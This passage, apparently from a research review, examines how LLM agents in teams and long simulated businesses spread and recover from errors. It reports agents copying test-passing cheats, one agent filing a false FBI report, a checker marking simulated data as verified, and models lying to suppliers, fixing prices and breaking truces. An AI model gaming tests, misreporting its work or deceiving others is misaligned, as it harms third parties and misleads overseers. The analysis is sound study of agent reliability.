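Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

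Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 did after two warnings. But in an experiment where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

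Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbours' latest programs, without labels. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% of agents over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

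In one experiment, discarding the conversation between problems removed most of the carry-over in cheating, which supports the case for forgetting. When agents continued in the same conversation to a second problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, compared with 32% if that record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

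### Did the agents misread one another?

These experiments show that cheating spreads, but not that limited theory of mind causes it, because none of them varied how well the agents understood each other. Vaid suggests two other explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the teammate's program shows how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Copying your own work takes no theory of mind, so most of the copying probably didn't depend on it.

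A test for naive herding would show agents several examples of teammates cheating and tell some of the agents that all the examples came from one source. A naive agent would be influenced as much as if the teammates had worked separately. A better understanding of others could even make cheating worse, because an agent that knows what its grader rewards can see that cheating will be rewarded.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deficient theory of mind from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors, and from the correlated failures of agents that run on similar models. Any of the three can leave a whole team wrong, so a shared mistake alone does not show which one caused it.

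Some evidence also suggests that less capable models are better at resisting herding. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models remained more independent. It suggests that larger models write more persuasive arguments, which makes others more likely to defer. This counts in favour of bounded agents, but Claude Opus 5.5 is a strong model and never followed its teammates into cheating, so capability alone does not determine whether an agent follows the group.

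### Which teams contain errors

Hyland and colleagues would reply that a well-designed modular team isolates faults instead of spreading them. Whether a team isolates faults depends on how its agents are connected. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, each with the same token budget.

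In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks the results. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but lets the workers communicate directly to some extent.

| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks failed | Coordination failures |
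|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53% | none |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63% | 0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52% | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 55% | 12.4% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 54% | 1.8% |

The amplification factor estimates how far mistakes compound, based on records of the runs. The highest value comes from independent teams, whose agents never communicate, so it reflects errors that reach the final answer unchecked, not errors that spread from one agent to another. It also cannot mean that these teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if $n$ agents make independent errors and any one error spoils the result, the team fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent, and the teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3,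 and the averages in the table suggest a lower factor for every structure except the independent one. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

The same simple model shows how much a checker can help. Suppose four agents each have a 5% chance of making an error in their part of a task. Without a check, the team fails 18.5% of the time. If an orchestrator catches three in four errors, the failure rate drops to 4.9%, about the same as for one agent. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the orchestrator is equally likely to catch any of them, which is doubtful if it tends to miss the same errors as its workers. The orchestrator can also spread errors, because a mistake in its instructions reaches every worker.

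The benefit of checking also depends on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study filings and news separately, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, centralised teams lowered the rate from 57% to 28%. The orchestrator split a three-step job into separate research, inventory and crafting roles, and the team used much of its budget on messages. These results come from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind late-2026 models.

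Chains of agents readily pass on errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a small error in the instructions of a team's first agent, and in chain-like teams the share of agents that adopted it rose step by step. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent is more likely to adopt an error when more of its neighbours have adopted it. If each of these neighbours has a 20% chance of persuading the agent, three together have a 49% chance. Giving three neighbours more weight than one is reasonable if they reached their view separately, but not if they all copied it from the same agent. The model doesn't show whether agents fail to ask where a claim came from.

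Splitting a system into modules contains a fault only if something at the boundary can detect the fault. A permission system can stop a misled agent from deleting a database, but an interface that checks only the format of a message will pass on a false message if it is correctly formatted. Hyland and colleagues also list provenance records, which show where information came from, among the tools for building such teams. These records could prevent the double counting. If a record shows that nine opinions rest on one observation, even an agent with a shallow theory of mind can count that observation only once. For code, Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop other agents from copying them.

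Checking also conflicts with the aim of keeping every agent bounded. Hyland and colleagues warn that an orchestrator with general abilities and unrestricted access would recreate the single powerful agent they want to avoid, so they would limit the orchestrator too. But a more limited orchestrator may catch fewer errors. In the example with four agents, if the orchestrator catches half the errors instead of three-quarters, the team's failure rate almost doubles, from 4.9% to 9.6%.

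## What long runs of language-model agents show

Most of the experiments so far isolate one mechanism, such as a planted error or a missing rule. In a long run on a realistic task, all these mechanisms can act at once. Simulated businesses are a common test because a run can cover a whole year and ends with a sum of money, so the effect of the agent's mistakes can be measured in money.

### A vending machine and the FBI

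In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had nine language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered goods from suppliers by email, set prices, and told a second agent when to restock the machine and collect the cash. None of these steps is hard, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The model could see the last 30,000 tokens of its history and had several places to store notes.

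Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that derailed, and Sonnet made no sales in its worst run.

The trouble usually began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning. They often came later in the day, so the agent's attempt to restock failed. Checking the inventory again a few hours later would have solved the problem, but many agents looked for another explanation instead.

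In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misread the rules, believing that the business would fail after ten days without sales rather than after ten days in a row without paying the $2 fee. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When the fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. After the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and, later, that the laws of physics ruled out the business's existence.

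By the agent's own count, the fees had come to $24 by then, and it still had $476. The failure was brittle because a delivery a few hours late ended the business, and the agent could not recover. Yet the direct loss was under 5% of its money. The loss stayed small because the only unavoidable cost was $2 a day and because the emails were simulated. An agent with the same false belief and a real email account would have sent a false crime report.

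A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, behaved almost as if it held a grudge. It checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money. It then emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded more than $30,000 over a $272.50 order. The sliding window dropped old messages from its history, but the dispute continued, probably because each new email repeated the accusation.

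Some runs did recover. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and produced hundreds of useless replies. It recovered because a delivery email was still in its inbox. It reread the email, noticed that the date in it was later than its failed attempt to restock, and started selling again.

### More memory helped some agents and hurt others

Backlund and Petersson also directly varied how much history the agent could see, giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse. This result favors short memory more than the claim about bounded agents requires, since that claim would allow agents with less memory to perform somewhat worse. But it comes from one small 2024 model with five runs per setting, and results varied widely between runs. The comparison also measured average results, which are weak evidence about the worst ones.

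If running out of memory caused the breakdowns, agents should have failed around when their 30,000 tokens filled up. The table shows averages over five runs for four of the nine models.

| Model | Day the memory filled | Day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the date the memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. This is convincing for Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which on average stopped selling long before the harness removed anything. It is less convincing for Sonnet, which had been working with an incomplete history for seven weeks and could have lost something important at any point. The dates rule out a sudden failure when the memory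 fills, but not slower damage from forgetting.

Vending-Bench 2, a later and harder version of the benchmark, runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in that time. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version where models compete with each other. That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, although rivals at the same location make money harder to earn.

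One result from the newer version suggests, by contrast, that forgetting may hurt an agent. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at its "High" reasoning setting than at "Max". At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled the context window sooner and more than doubled the number of compactions. Andon Labs suspects that the agent did worse because it forgot more, but the extra reasoning could also have changed its decisions directly. If Andon Labs is right, Opus 4.8 benefited from memory that GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, had not been able to use.

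### When a mistake becomes a policy

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *MerchantBench* that an agent's notes can make a mistake persist for most of a simulated year. Their agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, starting with 3,000 yuan, including a security deposit, and room for 50 products. They chose from almost 99,000 real products and didn't learn about refunds and bad reviews until days after a sale.

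Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses. The simpler one, ReAct, prompted the model to save important information when its history reached 160,000 tokens, then cut the history to the latest 30,000. The other, Hermes, summarised old history and added tools for notes, planning and writing code. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, ended with 27% of the average earned by three people with no experience in online retail. Six of the 16 combinations earned less than a simple program without a language model. Once a day, the program dropped products that had not sold for a week or whose supplier had problems, and replaced them with products from a market report.

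In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. This was false because demand for each product in the simulation was independent. The agent kept acting on the theory, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. The model took careful notes, using the memory tool 261 times over its three runs with Hermes and labelling its theories as validated or rejected, but this did not prevent the mistake. Each product it removed also left it with less evidence about what sold.

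On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end of the simulation as day 285 and stopped adding products, with 83 days still to go. It noticed the error when day 285 passed and the shop was still open. Both agents relied on something false in memory. Qwen3.7-Max could catch its error because the date soon passed, but an agent with a wrong theory about customers may never see it plainly contradicted.

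Hermes, the harness with the richer memory, produced both the most persistent mistakes and the best results. Average final assets were 53% higher with Hermes than with ReAct, and seven of the eight models did better with it. Hermes changed several things at once, so its richer memory may not explain the gain, but these results don't show that the agents should have remembered less.

Khanal and colleagues found notes less helpful. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks with and without a notepad whose contents the harness added to every prompt. On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the notepad lowered the partial-credit scores of six models and made no clear difference to the other four. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, falling from 0.85 to 0.71. The experiment limited both the number of steps and the total text the model could read, and the notes used up some of each. The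 result therefore shows that notes can do more harm than good under fixed limits, but not that remembering is itself harmful. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, also found that adding more software around a model does not consistently make it more reliable.

### What happened in 95 failed runs

A final balance doesn't show where a run went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which described the renamed account, Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly answering research questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against that fault, and any attempt to correct it.

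In the runs where the timing could be measured, the typical fault appeared 18% of the way through, and about two-thirds of the run then passed before the failure became visible. The most common faults were bad decisions made with adequate information, and the second most common were invented facts or results. In 74 runs, the agents stored the resulting error and used it again.

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually nobody mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent, for instance, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Someone or something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and made a new plan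 based on the same false belief.

This last finding is less surprising given that every run in the sample had failed and the researchers looked for a fault that led to the failure. A fault that an agent completely corrected would not have counted, and the run might have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. The sample therefore cannot show how often agents recover, and it overstates how often they ignore evidence.

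Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much people would agree with its annotations. They could compare them with human labels of the decisive mistake for 88 of the runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of those. Some disagreement is expected because the first error can come before the decisive one. A reader who knows that a run failed may also find a contradiction more obvious than it was at the time.

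Forgetting could have prevented only some of these failures. Wang and colleagues judged that resetting the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. A short memory is less selective than a reset, because it removes old information whether it is true or false. In most of these runs, it might also have removed the evidence that could have exposed the error.

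### Survival depends on recovery

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show why recovery matters so much. At each step, a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$, fails for good with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. If $c_t$ and $x_t$ are the chances that a run is clean or contaminated after $t$ steps, then

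$$c_{t+1}=(1-q)\,c_t+r\,x_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=q\,c_t+(1-b-r)\,x_t$$

and the chance that it has not failed is $c_t+x_t$. Once a run is contaminated, it recovers before it fails with probability $r/(r+b)$. The table shows the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps when $b$ is 5%. The first and fourth rows use Wang and colleagues' illustrative numbers, and the others are variations on them.

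| Case | New errors, $q$ | Recovery, $r$ | Not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 3% | 0% | 11% |
| No recovery, half as many errors | 1.5% | 0% | 31% |
| Slow recovery | 3% | 5% | 31% |
| Fast recovery | 3% | 25% | 64% |
| Slow recovery, twice as many errors | 6% | 5% | 13% |

A small chance of recovery helps as much here as halving the number of errors. The last row shows the problem with relying on forgetting. If a short memory drops a false belief after 20 steps on average, the recovery rate is 5%. But if the agent also makes twice as many new errors because it has lost true information, almost all of the benefit disappears.

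Real rates will change during a run, so the percentages are only illustrations. But the model gives a useful way to compare two memory designs, by measuring how each affects both new errors and recovery. Recovery also depends on how visible an error is. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents reported an explicit tool error in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The researchers judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, though nobody has rerun those tasks with such a checker.

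### Do stronger models fail worse?

If limits make failures milder, more capable models should fail worse. Khanal and colleagues seem to have found this. On tasks that would take a person at least two hours, two of the strongest models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had "meltdowns" in 19% and 13% of runs. The other eight models had them in 0% to 4% of runs. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control.

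Their entropy-based detector, described earlier, probably explains part of the difference. The researchers set its threshold at 1.711 bits, which an agent exceeds by using four different tools in five calls. The detector also required entropy to rise, but any rise was enough. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests could meet both conditions while working normally. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also had the highest partial-credit scores on these tasks, at 0.87 and 0.89, which does not suggest frequent collapse. Weaker models kept to a few tools and often failed without setting off the detector.

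Strong models can also fail suddenly. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online shop for a year, five times each. Four of the models went bankrupt in some runs. Two GPT-5.5 runs ended by day 17, before any money from sales had come in. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, multiplying its starting money by about 14, but ranked 16th out of 18 at avoiding fraud.

Besides robustness and safety, Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task) and predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail). *MerchantBench* shows why consistency needs a separate measure. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes had the highest average assets, about 59,000 yuan, but the standard deviation over its three runs was 55% of that average. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct averaged about 41,000 yuan with a standard deviation of only 3%, so a shop owner who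 could not afford a bad year might well choose it instead.

### Consistent errors and random ones

The fear behind the case for bounded agents is that a capable agent will pursue a wrong goal steadily and effectively. An agent can also fail by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

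$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose a shop should order 100 cans a week. One agent always orders 140, and another orders 60 or 140 with equal probability. Both have a mean squared error of 1,600, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance. For multiple-choice questions, they calculate bias and variance from the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

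In tests of several 2025 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so a second comparison used only answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers still had a larger share of error from variance, even though it was about as accurate as the shorter half.

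The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right goal before learning to pursue it reliably over many steps.

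Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This weakens one reason for wanting bounded agents, but the failures can still be serious. The careless assistant in the earlier purchasing example, which occasionally cancelled the firm's insurance by accident, was dangerous because its mistakes were random.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can also rise while error from both variance and bias falls. If total error falls from 40 to 10 and the variance share rises from 50% to 80%, error from variance falls from 20 to 8 and error from bias falls from 20 to 2.

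Averaging reduces random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for a multiple-choice question, but an agent cannot average ten attempts at sending an email.

The study's tasks had clear right answers, so the researchers did not expect the models to have learned a wrong goal from them. They warn that if developers specify a goal badly, a more capable model may pursue the wrong goal more consistently, and bias will then dominate.

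### Agents that lie to suppliers and fix prices

A vending agent's score is its bank balance, which leaves out everyone else's interests. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a lower quote from another distributor and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for goods. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

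Claude Opus 5 also invented rival quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for its GPT rival and one for Kimi. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

This is the best support in these long runs for the view that a limited mind does less harm. An invented quote helps only if the supplier believes it, so using one well takes some theory of mind. Claude 3.5 Haiku also made wild demands on a supplier, but they were too absurd to work, while the newer models' lies were plausible. These runs weren't failures by the benchmark's measure, since Opus 5 had the highest balance. Suppliers, competitors and customers bore the losses, which the score did not count.

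However, misconduct did not rise steadily with capability. Opus 4.8, which came after Opus 4.7, showed only one of these behaviours, price-fixing, and did so less often than earlier models. It also compacted its history far more often at its highest setting. Forgetting could explain its better conduct, but so could differences in the two models' training. A fair test would compare the conduct of one model at several memory lengths.

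Memory limits can also make deception harder to judge. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. The denial was a lie if the agent still had a record of its advice, but it may have been an honest mistake if compaction had removed that record. The competitors lose the same amount either way, but only a lie would be evidence of scheming.

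### What limited the losses

Long runs give better evidence about how often agents fail than about how bad a failure can get. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Small samples easily miss the catastrophic ones. An agent with a 45% chance of disaster in each run has about a 5% chance of getting through five runs without one. Even 48 clean runs would be compatible with a disaster rate of one run in 17.

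The tests also limit the damage an agent can do. In 92 of the 95 failed runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system, so the usual result was a wrong answer or none. The simulated shops could lose only simulated money. In the real shop that Claudius ran, people approved every purchase, whereas the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails could act on a real inbox. An agent's access is a better guide to the possible loss than the length of its memory.

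An agent's access matters most when it forgets what it has already done. Wang and colleagues note that some current systems can return an agent to an earlier state after an error, but the agent may then repeat a payment because its restored memory doesn't include the first one. In one benchmark they cite, leading models duplicated an action in 56% to 74% of runs in which the original request was still being processed or had arrived twice.

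Adding an idempotency key to every action, a remedy outside the agent's memory, reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The key is a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. It has to stay the same when the agent writes the request again, and it may not if a language model words the request differently the second time. Backups can similarly turn a permanent loss into an interruption when an agent deletes data, provided that they are recent and the agent has no permission to delete them as well.
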